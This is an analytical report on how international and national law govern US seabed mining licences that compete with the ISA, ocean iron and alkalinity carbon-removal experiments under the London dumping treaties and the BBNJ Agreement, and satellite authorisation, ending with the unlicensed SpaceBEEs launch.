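In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up seabed mining in American waters and beyond. His administration and its supporters in Congress justify this mainly by the need to secure mineral supplies. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) warned in a January memo that China holds more exploration licences than any other country, covering 92,000 square miles, and could use the world's dependence on minerals to coerce the United States and its allies. TMC's chief executive, Gerard Barron, had made a similar case to the same committee, describing a race in which Western companies lead in offshore technology and China dominates processing on land, according to Islands Business' *Miner applies to exploit deep sea under controversial Trump executive order*. However, China's licences are ISA contracts,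 so the comparison does not by itself explain why American companies need a separate system. The stronger argument for one is that ISA contractors still cannot get permission to mine.

NOAA proposed changes to its regulations in July 2025 and published the final rule on 21 January 2026. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) identifies two main changes to the regulations, which dated from 1981 and 1989. A company may now apply for an exploration licence and a recovery permit together, whereas before it had to explore first. NOAA also formally asserted its authority to license mining beyond national jurisdiction. Some commenters argued that a change of this size needed its own environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act, but NOAA disagreed.

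The joint procedure favours a company that already has data about its site. TMC's subsidiaries NORI and TOML have explored the Clarion-Clipperton Zone for more than a decade under ISA contracts, and the ISA is investigating whether they have helped their American sister company.

### TMC USA's application

TMC USA first applied in 2025 for two exploration licences and one recovery permit. In December NOAA gave notice of the exploration requests as Applications A and B. The day after the new rule appeared, the company replaced Application A with a consolidated application and enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. NOAA stated in its notice of 19 August 2026 that the consolidated application covers the same area as the original Application A, so the company had asked to mine the whole area it had first asked only to explore.

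Accounts of NOAA's progress disagree on dates, partly because NOAA reviewed two versions of TMC's application. Andreotti (2026), in *Another Nail in the Coffin of Multilateralism?*, reports that TMC announced a finding of "substantial compliance" on 9 March. NOAA received an amended version on 19 March and later found it "fully compliant" with the information requirements. NOAA's notice does not date that finding, which TMC places on 28 April and Legal 500 in May. The finding of full compliance means that the paperwork is complete. NOAA added that the application's statements do not necessarily reflect its own views.

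Application B, for exploration only, is further along. It covers about 122,000 square kilometres, and NOAA certified it in May, according to mining.com's *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* (2026). In August NOAA announced that it would prepare an environmental impact statement on B, which it must finish before deciding on the licence.

NOAA's decision due in mid-December 2026 is on whether to certify the consolidated application, so headlines about a permit decision in December were misleading. The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026) explains that NOAA wrote on 3 November that it needed until mid-December, rather than the end of October, to review more than 1,600 public comments. After certification, NOAA must still publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments on it and decide whether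 to grant the licence and permit. TMC expects the permit before it starts testing its collection system at sea in the last quarter of 2027, though it had earlier hoped that the process would end in the first quarter of that year. Van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports that the NOAA official Erik Noble promised an industry conference in Japan a first recovery permit within 12 months. Promising a date before finishing the environmental review lets opponents argue that NOAA has already made up its mind.

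On 30 September the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA over its certification of Application B. According to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), NOAA withheld all the relevant material from the public, including studies of environmental effects and evidence that the company qualifies. Because the claim is about procedure, the groups could win without a ruling on whether the United States may license mining in the Area, and NOAA could then publish the documents and certify the application again.

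The lawsuit shows one way in which the American system is more open than the ISA's. An environmental group cannot bring a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, but the 1980 Act lets anyone with a valid legal interest that the mining may harm sue NOAA for neglecting a mandatory duty, or sue a permit holder for breaking the permit's conditions. Other American environmental laws also apply. A miner with a US licence is therefore still bound by rules, but critics of the licence object that the wrong authority has written and enforced them, and that an American permit includes no equivalent of the ISA's duty to share the proceeds with developing countries.

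### Two sets of claims on one seabed

Other companies have followed TMC USA. *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026), published in October by the environmental news service Mongabay, found that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications since April 2025. Nine appeared to be active, and NOAA had published six of those in full. Several applicants are very new. UiT lists American Metal, the parent of two applicants, as incorporated in January 2025, and two other applicants as incorporated in May and August of that year.

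The most detailed totals appear in UA.News' *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km*, which summarises the analysis:

| Clarion-Clipperton Zone | Area (km²) |
|---|---|
| Seven US applications, from six companies | 727,738 |
| Lockheed Martin's two licences | 234,896 |
| US total | 962,634 |
| 17 ISA exploration contracts | 1.23 million |

The US total equals nearly 80 per cent of the area under ISA contracts, or about half of the area that the ISA has set aside for mining, including its reserved areas. The total includes every application as if NOAA had approved it unchanged, but excludes another claim of 147,430 square kilometres whose coordinates are not public. Most of the total is area requested in applications. Without Lockheed's two old licences, the applications equal about 59 per cent of the ISA's contract area.

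Alberts and Alegría found three kinds of overlap between the claims. In one, American applicants want the same seabed. NOAA can settle those disputes because the Act gives priority to whoever first files an adequate application and forbids conflicting licences.

Other applications cover seabed that the ISA has already contracted out, which puts NOAA's authority in conflict with the ISA's. Parts of TMC USA's area lie within the contract areas of NORI and TOML, so one corporate group would hold both titles and no rival would object. If NOAA licensed an area held by an unrelated ISA contractor, two companies could hold valid titles to the same nodules from different authorities. No court has jurisdiction over both the ISA's contractor and the US government to decide which title prevails.

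The third kind of overlap, with areas that the ISA reserves for developing countries, may be the easiest to ignore because often no contractor has yet claimed the site and so no company has a business there to protect. Countries that might have mined the site later would lose that chance, and they would have to rely on the ISA or other governments to object.

### The case for mining as a high seas freedom

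NOAA's communications director, Kim Doster, told Mongabay that the United States regards exploring and mining the deep seabed as high seas freedoms, which it must exercise with "reasonable regard to the interests of other states". Her wording follows the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, to which the United States is a party. That convention lists navigation, fishing, laying cables and overflight as freedoms and allows for others.

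The argument for the licence starts from the rule that a treaty does not bind a non-party. Part XI of UNCLOS created new institutions and duties, which states outside the treaty never accepted. On this view, those states are still governed by the older principle that any state may do on the high seas whatever international law does not forbid. Collecting nodules does not amount to claiming the seabed, just as catching fish does not amount to claiming the ocean. The 1980 Act accordingly disclaims ownership of the seabed and regulates only people and ships that the United States may regulate anyway.

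Supporters add that even if a customary ban on unilateral mining developed later, it would not bind the United States. International lawyers generally accept that a state is not bound by a customary rule if it persistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States passed its own mining law in 1980, voted against UNCLOS in 1982 and issued licences in 1984. Seven other industrialised countries joined it in the Provisional Understanding, which suggests that no general ban existed then.

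### The case for the ISA's exclusive authority

The law is much clearer for the parties to UNCLOS. Under Article 137, all rights to the Area's minerals belong to humankind as a whole, and the ISA acts on its behalf. No state or company may acquire rights to these minerals except under Part XI, and the parties may not recognise rights acquired in any other way. Article 153 requires miners to work through the ISA. Islands Business reports that the ISA Secretary-General believes mining without the ISA's approval would violate international law.

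The ISA's supporters must rely on customary international law to extend that conclusion to the United States. They point out that the United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the Area is the common heritage of mankind, and that Congress wrote the same principle into the 1980 Act. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement but did not ratify it, and for the next three decades it issued no new licences and took part in ISA meetings as an observer. Perkins Coie notes that it has also long treated much of UNCLOS as customary law. On this view, its objections were neither consistent nor persistent, and it is the only one of the industrialised states that once licensed mining together that has not joined the treaty.

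The near-universal membership of UNCLOS does not by itself show that Part XI binds non-parties as customary law. Parties may comply simply because the treaty binds them, not because they believe non-parties have the same duty. In *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining*, Berman, Owley and Broad support a moratorium on mining but list common heritage among the principles whose customary status is disputed. UiT states only that American licensing "may" contravene customary law.

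The argument from customary law is strongest against exclusive claims to the seabed. Fish stocks can recover from a season's catch, but nodules take millions of years to form, so whoever mines a site in practice uses it up. Reserving a 65,000-square-kilometre block to one company for twenty years therefore looks much more like appropriation than a trawler's catch does. NOAA can answer that its licences exclude only Americans and the nationals of reciprocating states. That makes its legal position safer but the licence less valuable, because investors cannot rely on it to keep out miners from non-reciprocating states.

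Even if customary law forbids appropriation of the seabed, it is harder to argue that customary law also requires an American company to get a contract from the ISA. Without that requirement, it would bind non-parties to a principle without giving any authority the power to apply it to them.

The American case is harder to make where claims overlap. It relies on a freedom that states must exercise with reasonable regard for others, and removing nodules from a site that another country's company has spent years exploring is hard to reconcile with that duty. The Act's first finding, on interference with other states' freedoms, raises the same problem in American law. An opponent in a US court would probably do better relying on that finding than on UNCLOS, because American judges apply a clear Act of Congress even where it conflicts with customary international law. No opponent can take the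 United States to the Seabed Disputes Chamber without its consent. The Chamber could give the ISA another advisory opinion, but it would not bind the United States.

### Where the treaty parties have a hold

The parties to UNCLOS cannot revoke an American licence, but they have authority over many of the companies needed to use it. One example is TMC USA's supply chain, which includes the partners that UiT lists from the company's application and those named in TMC's own account of its plans.

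| Part of the chain | Company or ship | Treaty party with a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | The Metals Company | Canada |
| Offshore contractor | Allseas | Switzerland and the Netherlands |
| Production ship | *Hidden Gem* | Malta |
| First processing plant | PAMCO | Japan |
| Other contract partner | Glencore | Switzerland |

These countries could refuse to recognise the company's title to the minerals, forbid their own companies to help it, or support the ISA in making contractors choose between the two systems.

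### Refusing to recognise title to the ore

Under Article 137, a treaty party must treat the American title to the nodules as invalid. Andreotti cites an argument that this duty, read with Articles 138 and 139, also requires states to take reasonable steps to stop their nationals from dealing in the minerals. A government could tell customs officers to turn the ore away, and its courts could refuse to enforce a sale of the cargo or a loan secured on it.

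PAMCO's plant at Hachinohe, Japan, would be the first place to test this. TMC wants to build its own refinery in Brownsville, Texas, but considers it a challenge to have it ready for the first nodules, so it may use PAMCO's plant. Japan's duty to supervise mining does not clearly extend to PAMCO, because smelting on land is not an activity in the Area. Non-recognition does extend to PAMCO, because it applies to the minerals wherever they are shipped. If Japan refused to admit the ore, TMC would have to find another plant or delay production.

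Japan may not want to refuse. It has signed a memorandum with the United States on cooperation in deep seabed mining, which Andreotti treats as a sign that some states are aligning with Washington. The measure would also become much less effective once the Texas plant opened, because the ore would then travel from the high seas to a country that accepts the title. Other governments could try to exclude the refined nickel and cobalt, but they would need to trace metal that looks the same as metal mined on land, and importers might have no records of its origin.

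### Stopping ships, suppliers and financiers

Article 139 allows governments to act before anyone collects a nodule. It makes each party responsible for ensuring that the state itself, its enterprises, its nationals, and foreigners whom the state or its nationals effectively control respect Part XI when they carry out activities in the Area. Canada can therefore be responsible for a subsidiary in the United States whose parent company is in Canada. The test of control need not be the one that the ISA uses for sponsorship.

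This is a due diligence duty. UiT argues that states cannot meet it by doing nothing, and that they should consider expressly banning unauthorised mining, with criminal penalties. Most parties have not begun to pass such laws, and the few existing laws predate the revival of American licensing. Where a national controls a foreign subsidiary, the law would also have to cover conduct abroad, which some governments normally avoid regulating.

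The commentary's strategic point depends on NOAA's technology test, which requires applicants to show that they can do the work. The applicants do not have the equipment they need, so they cite partners, mostly from countries that have joined UNCLOS. The newest applicant, American Deep Sea Minerals, named four suitable ships, flagged in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. If those three states told shipowners not to take part, the company would have less evidence to give NOAA. But it could look for other ships, and exploration ships need not be nearly as specialised as mining ships.

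TMC USA's production plan is more exposed because Allseas is central to it. Allseas is preparing *Hidden Gem* to meet production targets for the first two years, after which the two companies expect to need a second ship to reach 12 million tonnes of wet nodules a year. Lawyers disagree about what counts as "activities in the Area". The broadest view includes finance, fuel and design work. A narrower one, which UiT attributes to Nollkaemper, covers the development, commissioning and operation of the collection system. Allseas's work falls within both. A Swiss or Dutch ban would therefore affect the part of the project that TMC would find hardest to replace, and several alternative engineering firms are also based in treaty states.

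Malta has less power over the project than the table suggests. As the flag state, it could order *Hidden Gem* not to mine without an ISA contract. But the 1980 Act requires ships used for commercial recovery to have US registration, so *Hidden Gem* would have to leave the Maltese register before production. Malta can therefore obstruct only the preparations made under its flag, whereas the Netherlands and Switzerland would keep their power over Allseas whatever flag the ship flew.

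Restrictions on finance look less promising. Treaty parties could forbid their banks to lend to the project, but two US government agencies are considering support for the Brownsville plant, and The Metals Company does not plan to raise other money on the capital markets until at least one of its applications for government funding is complete. If granted, this public money from a non-party would replace loans from the lenders covered by Article 139.

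Canada could act against the parent and has some reason to, because it supports a moratorium. It would first have to decide that the parent effectively controls TMC USA, which is much easier to conclude about a subsidiary than about a company with scattered shareholders. The parent could respond by moving its registration to the United States. That would take time and might drive away investors, but it would remove Canada's most direct claim to jurisdiction.

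Governments also have reasons not to act. A country that bans its own contractors gives up business while other countries may keep theirs, and it risks a dispute with the United States. Andreotti thinks legal action between states over the issue is unlikely. A coordinated ban would reduce the concern about lost business, because Allseas could not lose the work to a rival from another treaty state.

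### Making contractors choose

The ISA can act without waiting for national laws. It could suspend, terminate or refuse to extend the contract of any company whose corporate group also applies to NOAA, if it can show a breach by the contractor itself. A&O Shearman describes the ISA's inquiry into NORI and TOML as a response to attempts to mine without ISA oversight. A finding against them could give other contractors a reason to stay out of the American system.

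The threat of terminating TMC's ISA contracts gives the ISA some leverage over the company. The contracts preserve a second route to the minerals if American courts stop the first, and they give TMC's subsidiaries exclusive rights that every treaty party must respect. Some people hope that losing the contracts would drive investors away, but UiT doubts it, because interest in critical minerals and progress at NOAA could soften the effect on TMC's share price. Termination would also end most of the ISA's influence, because the company would no longer owe it reports or have an extension to lose, and TMC USA could continue with its American application. The ISA has not carried out the threat so far, and it extended NORI's contract in July while the inquiry was still open.

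A company that has never dealt with the ISA does not face this choice. In March 2026 Deep Sea Minerals Corp., another Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary had applied for an exploration licence in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Because the company has no ISA contract to lose and no sponsoring state to answer to, Andreotti considers it a more destabilising challenge than TMC. Canada could still act against it under Article 139 because the parent company is Canadian, but the ISA has no contract through which to act.

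## Ocean fertilisation and carbon removal: one experiment under several treaties

Ocean carbon removal has no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority. A company that wants to spread iron or an alkaline substance on the high seas, to make the water absorb more carbon dioxide, must apply to a national regulator. The international rules that the regulator applies come mainly from two treaties against dumping waste at sea, which states wrote in 1972 and 1996 with other materials in mind. A treaty on the biodiversity of the high seas, in force since January 2026, adds duties for the same experiment.

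### How iron and alkalinity remove carbon

The ocean absorbs about a quarter of current carbon dioxide emissions, according to *Marine geoengineering*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Carbon removal is an attempt to raise that share.

Iron fertilisation relies on phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the marine food web. Some waters have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron, and releasing iron there from a ship can set off a bloom. The algae take up dissolved carbon dioxide as they grow, and the surface water then absorbs more from the air. If animals and bacteria eat the algae near the surface, much of that carbon soon returns to the atmosphere. *Geoengineering*, a chapter of the United Nations' ocean assessment, explains that lasting removal requires the carbon to sink or become buried where decay cannot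 release it. A bloom alone therefore does not show that carbon has been removed. Blooms can also be toxic, use up oxygen and disrupt food webs.

Adding alkali to seawater converts dissolved carbon dioxide, which can escape back into the air, into bicarbonate (CO₂ + OH⁻ → HCO₃⁻), and the water can then absorb more carbon dioxide from the air. Operators can dissolve lime or ground rock, or produce the alkalinity with electricity. Xinhua's *Scientists urge local approach to enhance seawater alkalinity for CO2 removal* (2026) reports that bicarbonate can remain in the ocean for millennia. The method does not depend on sinking algae, but it is hard to establish how much extra carbon the water takes up once currents have spread the alkali, and quarrying and grinding rock cause emissions. A US National Academies report, which State of the Planet's *New Report* (2026) summarises, found the method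 promising but uncertain in its carbon removal, environmental effects and life-cycle emissions.

Scientists first hoped that alkalinity might remove billions of tonnes a year. Lennart Bach of the University of Tasmania, whose study Xinhua covered, now recommends small local projects, such as treating wastewater with silicates or using surplus power from a wind farm. These would mostly operate near land, where coastal states have far more control than on the high seas.

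### Why a dumping treaty covers a climate experiment

The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it eventually, rely on national permits for dumping at sea. Usually the state where a ship loads the material decides whether to issue one. If the ship loads in a country outside the treaty, the ship's flag state decides. The Convention bans the dumping of certain substances and lets governments permit others. The Protocol bans all dumping except for a short list of materials, which still need a permit. The parties meet every year at the headquarters of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), but neither the meeting nor the IMO can grant or withdraw a permit.

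Both treaties define dumping as deliberate disposal at sea. Each definition excludes placing material in the sea for another purpose, unless doing so is contrary to the treaty's aims. Spreading iron to produce a plankton bloom has such a purpose, so whether the treaties cover fertilisation depends on whether it conflicts with their aim of protecting the sea.

The question became urgent in 2007, when the company Planktos announced iron experiments off the Galápagos Islands. The treaties' scientific groups issued a statement of concern, and that November the parties agreed that fertilisation came within their remit (IMO, *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*). Freestone and Rayfuse (2008), in *Ocean iron fertilization and international law*, also concluded that the dumping rules govern it. They argued that selling carbon credits from fertilisation would be inconsistent with international law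 until independent research showed that it worked and that its benefits outweighed the risks.

In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol resolved that states should not allow ocean fertilisation other than legitimate scientific research. Two years later, their *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010) adopted a framework for judging, case by case, whether a proposal is legitimate research. Unlike a treaty amendment, these resolutions do not bind states, though a government can give them force through its own law.

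In 2008, the parties to a third treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), had already asked governments to prevent fertilisation until there was adequate science and global regulation, except for small-scale research in coastal waters. An iron experiment on the high seas could therefore qualify as legitimate research under the London resolution but fall outside the CBD's narrower exception. A state that belongs to all three treaties has to choose which exception to apply.

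### The amendment of 2013

The London Protocol's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013) would turn the policy on fertilisation into treaty law. It adds article 6bis, which bars parties from allowing material to be placed at sea for any geoengineering activity listed in a new annex 4, unless the listing provides for a permit. The annex lists only ocean fertilisation, and a state may consider a permit for it only if the activity is legitimate scientific research.

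Under the text that the parties adopted, the amendment's new ban covers only methods listed in annex 4. Ocean alkalinity enhancement is not listed, so the amendment would not regulate it even if it were in force. The IMO's overview instead describes the amendment as a ban on all marine geoengineering except the listed methods.

Annex 5 sets out how a regulator must assess an application. The applicant describes the material, site, purpose and expected effects, including effects across borders. The regulator notifies countries that may be affected, consults them, and should seek their consent. Research proposals need peer review, a commitment to publish the results and enough money to finish the work. The research should not produce direct financial gain, which is hard to reconcile with selling carbon credits from the experiment. If information is lacking, the regulator must ask for more or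 refuse the permit.

Only nine states had accepted the amendment by November 2025, and 37 of the Protocol's 55 parties must do so before it takes effect (Dixon, 2025, *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*). Three of the nine had accepted it in the previous year. At that rate, the remaining 28 acceptances would take more than nine years. Even then, the amendment would bind only the states that had accepted it (IMO, 2013, *Notification of amendments to the LP 1996*), so up to 18 parties could still not be bound by it.

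Meanwhile, the 2013 resolution keeps the 2008 and 2010 resolutions in place for all parties. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) contains a legal working group's draft of a further resolution, and in 2025 the parties agreed to keep working on one.

### The iron off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation (HSRC) released more than 100 tonnes of iron-rich material about 200 nautical miles west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. The company hoped the resulting bloom would feed young salmon and earn money from carbon credits. In *The Haida Salmon Restoration Project* (2012), HSRC claimed to have turned clear blue water into a "verdant emerald sea".

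Residents of Old Massett told CBC that their village voted for the project after three meetings in 2011 (*B.C. village's ocean fertilization experiment probed*, 2013). One resident recalled the village's economic development officer promising jobs and saying he already had customers for the credits. The vote could establish the village's support for the project, but it could not replace a federal permit. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents all Haida people, was preparing a resolution to reserve such decisions for the whole nation, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Canadian government knew of plans to dump iron into the Pacific*.

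Canada's environment ministry said it had warned the company that a release inside or outside the 200-mile limit would break the Canadian Environmental Protection Act unless it was legitimate research. The ministry had received no application, according to CityNews 1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012). The project's backers called it lawful research that complied with the law of the sea. If the ministry gave its warning before July, it knew of the plan and left the company to apply. Campaigners accused the government of complicity, and the ministry declined to comment because it was investigating.

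Staff of ETC Group (2013), a campaign group that monitors new technologies, heard a rumour of the release on 9 October at a CBD meeting in India, from people who had seen internal Canadian government emails. Canada informed the other London parties at their meeting of 29 October to 2 November, more than three months after the iron entered the water. The parties asked a working group to draft a statement of concern. Australia had proposed text for the 2013 amendment in early July 2012, so the amendment was not simply a response to the release.

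Enforcement fell to Canada. In March 2013 its officers obtained search warrants for HSRC's offices, a seafood company's offices and the ship *Ocean Pearl*. HSRC challenged the investigation in the Supreme Court of British Columbia and lost in February 2014, when it potentially faced ten charges, according to infonews.ca's *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*. Canada had a rule and the power to apply it to a company with offices and a ship on its coast. But because nobody could remove the iron from the sea, requiring a permit before the release is more useful than prosecuting the company afterwards.

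### A permitted trial, and the decisions of 2025 and 2026

A more recent trial followed the permit procedure. In 2025, after taking public comments, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a permit under the American ocean dumping law for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution to release sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, in the Gulf of Maine. The scientists carried out the release that August. The United States belongs to the London Convention but not to the Protocol, so the 2013 amendment could not bind it. The trial shows that a national permit can work without the amendment, at least when a research institute is willing to apply.

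Dixon reports that delegates in 2025 were concerned about private projects that hoped to sell carbon credits but did not necessarily obtain permits or share their results. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol had already stated in 2023 that states should defer four techniques other than ocean fertilisation, including ocean alkalinity enhancement, except for legitimate research (IMO, *LC 45 LP 18*, 2023). They issued another statement in 2025. According to the text from that year's meeting, some parties raised the possible effects on developing countries and small island states, and these countries' need for information and resources. The meeting also re-established a group to clarify how the treaties apply to the newer methods.

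Some governments would like to add these methods to the 2013 amendment, but they disagree about whether parties can amend it before it is in force. If they cannot, regulating ocean alkalinity enhancement by treaty will have to wait until 28 more parties accept the existing amendment, which covers ocean fertilisation, or until enough parties accept a new one.

The parties took a quicker route at their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that they adopted frameworks for assessing research into fertilisation, alkalinity and the sinking of biomass, such as seaweed or crop waste. A proposal must have a legitimate scientific purpose and include an environmental assessment, consultation, peer review and monitoring. The parties want more research before they consider anything beyond the research stage.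 MundoMaritimo's *OMI adopta marcos para evaluar las actividades de investigación en geoingeniería marina* notes that they adopted the frameworks by resolution. A regulator assessing an alkalinity trial now has an agreed method to follow, but the frameworks do not give the 2013 amendment legal force or extend it to alkalinity.

### What the high seas biodiversity treaty adds

The London parties also agreed in October to study how their treaties relate to the BBNJ Agreement, the treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. States adopted it under UNCLOS in June 2023. It reached the required 60 ratifications in 2025 and covers the two thirds of the ocean beyond national boundaries, according to Maritimafrica's *IMO welcomes a historic milestone for ocean conservation*.

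Part IV of the agreement covers environmental impact assessment. Before a party authorises an activity under its jurisdiction or control on the high seas, it must screen the activity if its effects may be more than minor or transitory, or are poorly understood. It must carry out a full assessment if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. The process includes public notice and consultation. A fertilisation trial would usually need at least a screening, because scientists do not yet understand its effects well.

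The state decides whether to authorise the activity. The treaty's Scientific and Technical Body can advise and comment but has no veto. *Considerations in the set up and functioning* (Hassanali, Gaebel and Harden-Davies, 2025) compares it with the ISA's LTC, which has a similar advisory task, and suggests starting with about 24 members rather than the LTC's 41. The comparison is more useful for designing the body than for judging its power, because it is very hard for the ISA's Council to reject an LTC recommendation, whereas a government may consider the new body's advice and authorise the activity anyway.

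### What it means not to "undermine" another body

Article 5 of the BBNJ Agreement requires parties to interpret and apply the Agreement in a way that promotes coherence with other relevant treaties and bodies and does not "undermine" them. The article does not define "undermine".

On a deferential reading, the BBNJ Agreement only fills gaps left by other bodies. If the London parties or the ISA already have procedures for an activity, BBNJ institutions should not impose different ones, even if they think the existing procedures are weak. Otherwise, companies and governments would face two sets of experts, and the older body's decisions would lose authority.

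The alternative is to treat the agreement as a minimum standard. On this view, a stricter assessment helps a body that exists to protect the sea achieve its purpose, and so does not undermine it. Part IV offers support for this view, since a party may skip its own assessment when another body's process has already covered the activity, but only if that assessment is equivalent or the activity complies with standards designed to keep its effects below the threshold for a full assessment.

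The minimum reading fits Part IV better, because the equivalence condition would have little point if any existing procedure were enough. But the party itself judges whether the condition is met, so a government that favours a project can judge a weak assessment to be equivalent. The practical result is then the same as under the deferential reading.

If a state that has joined both the London Protocol and the BBNJ Agreement receives an application to release alkalinity on the high seas, the deferential reading requires it to follow the London framework and do little more. Under the minimum reading, it must also compare the London assessment with Part IV of the BBNJ Agreement and make up for anything missing. The frameworks of October 2026 already require consultation, an environmental assessment and monitoring, so the additional work may be small. Neither reading would help an application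 for commercial iron fertilisation, because a favourable assessment under the BBNJ Agreement would not cancel the London parties' policy against fertilisation outside research.

The choice of reading matters more for seabed mining. Under the deference reading, a sponsoring state could rely on the ISA's assessment of a contractor. Under the minimum reading, it would have to check whether that assessment was equivalent, which would be difficult for commercial mining while the ISA's environmental rules remain unfinished. The state might then need its own assessment, and could withhold sponsorship if the results were poor.

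When a miner has only an American licence, the licensing agency, NOAA, has no duty under Part IV of the BBNJ Agreement, because the United States has not joined it. A flag state that has joined would still have to assess mining by its own ship. It could not use the "undermine" rule to justify deferring to NOAA, because the agreement protects certain international bodies and NOAA is a national agency.

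### Where the gaps and overlaps are

The position depends on who releases the material and from where:

| Activity | Who controls it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Iron released by a ship that loaded in a London party | That state's permit authority | A gap in enforcement if officials find out too late |
| Commercial alkalinity released from a ship | National law, guided by non-binding London statements | A gap in binding international rules |
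| Alkalinity added to wastewater on land | The coastal state | Outside the London amendment, but national pollution law can cover it |
| Alkalinity research on the high seas, by a party to both treaties | One government, under the London framework and Part IV | An overlap |
| Seabed mining under an ISA contract | The ISA and the sponsoring state, which may also owe a Part IV assessment | An overlap |

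The overlap in high seas research is unlikely to cause a conflict of authority, because the same government decides under both treaties. That government may have to do extra paperwork, but no foreign official can overrule its permit. In seabed mining, the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and the sponsoring state are separate authorities. If they disagree over whose assessment is good enough, a company could be left with an ISA contract and no sponsor.

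The gap is wider if a company loads its material in a state outside both London treaties and uses that state's ship. UNCLOS narrows the gap because Article 210 requires parties' dumping laws to be no less effective than the global rules, which lawyers usually take to mean the London rules. Whether a non-binding resolution on iron or a statement on alkalinity counts as a global rule is less certain.

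The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposes a new authority under UNCLOS to regulate ocean carbon removal. It could set binding rules for adding alkalinity as well as iron, and give companies one place to apply. But states would first have to agree to create it, and in twelve years only nine governments have accepted a much smaller change to the London Protocol. Like the ISA, the new authority would also have difficulty with companies from non-parties.

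## Satellites: national licences and the international frequency register

Countries that have not joined the main treaty are a smaller problem in space than at sea, because every major space power has joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Governments license satellites, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates their radio frequencies. But no international authority decides how many satellites an orbit can safely hold, or which of two satellites on a collision course should move.

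### What a state owes for its companies

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Companies need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This is stricter than the rule for seabed mining, where a sponsoring state owes only due diligence.

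Article VI does not define which state is "appropriate" or what the authorisation must cover. A company registered in one country may launch from a second and control its satellite from a third. Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control to the state that has the satellite on its registry, so that state is an obvious candidate. The orbital scientist Moriba Jah interprets Article VI to mean that nobody may operate in space without authorisation.

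The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching states liable for damage caused by their space objects. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If state A's space agency buys a launch from state B and the satellite later falls on a town in state C, C can demand full compensation from either A or B without proving fault, and whichever pays can ask the other for a share. If the satellite instead hits one of C's satellites in orbit, C must prove fault, which is difficult when no binding traffic rules establish who should have moved.

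If negotiations fail for a year, either side can call for a three-member claims commission, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. The convention also defines damage as harm to people or property. A state whose satellite breaks up and leaves debris in orbit therefore owes nothing under the convention until a fragment hits something, and the victim then has to work out whose fragment it was.

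### What the frequency register decides

Two satellite systems that use the same frequency can drown out each other's signals. The ITU's 193 member states try to prevent this through the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that they revise at a conference about every four years.

A company must file with the ITU through a government, which submits details of the planned satellites and frequencies years before launch. Governments whose systems might suffer interference then negotiate adjustments, and the ITU records the resulting frequency assignments in its Master International Frequency Register. Falle, Wright and colleagues explain in *One million (paper) satellites* that some types of filing work on a first come, first served basis, while others leave the operators to coordinate among themselves. Under the first come, first served rule, an early filing is valuable even if the company has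 not built anything.

A company with an entry in the register still needs a licence from its own government, and the ITU relies on national regulators to enforce the Radio Regulations. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* describes the organisation's radio mandate as coordinating spectrum and preventing harmful interference. If two constellations had compatible radios but were likely to collide, the ITU would therefore have no power to refuse either one.

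### Four satellites that the United States had refused

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in April 2017 for an experimental licence for four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs. The FCC licenses radio use, but it also considers orbital debris. It refused the application in December because the satellites measured less than 10 centimetres in one dimension, which made them too small to track reliably. In a letter quoted by SpaceNews, the FCC said the operators of other satellites might not get enough warning to avoid the SpaceBEEs.

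An Indian rocket carried the satellites into orbit anyway on 12 January 2018. Swarm had booked the flight through Spaceflight Industries, a Seattle broker that had a contract with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency.

Antrix and Spaceflight both left licensing to their customers. Antrix's contract made the customer responsible for obtaining permits from every authority with jurisdiction over the mission. After the launch, Antrix called the missing permission an "internal matter of US", as The Quint's *Space customers should get necessary government permissions* (2018) reported. Spaceflight told its customers that they were responsible for licences, and its president said he had always assumed that people would not launch without them. The FCC had refused permission, but it had no power over an Indian rocket, and no treaty required India to ask whether the FCC had approved the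 satellites on board.

India was a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory, so Antrix was wrong to treat the licence as a purely American matter. If a SpaceBEE had damaged property on the ground in a third country, that country could have claimed full compensation from India. It is less clear whether the United States was also a launching state, because lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch that one of its companies buys privately.

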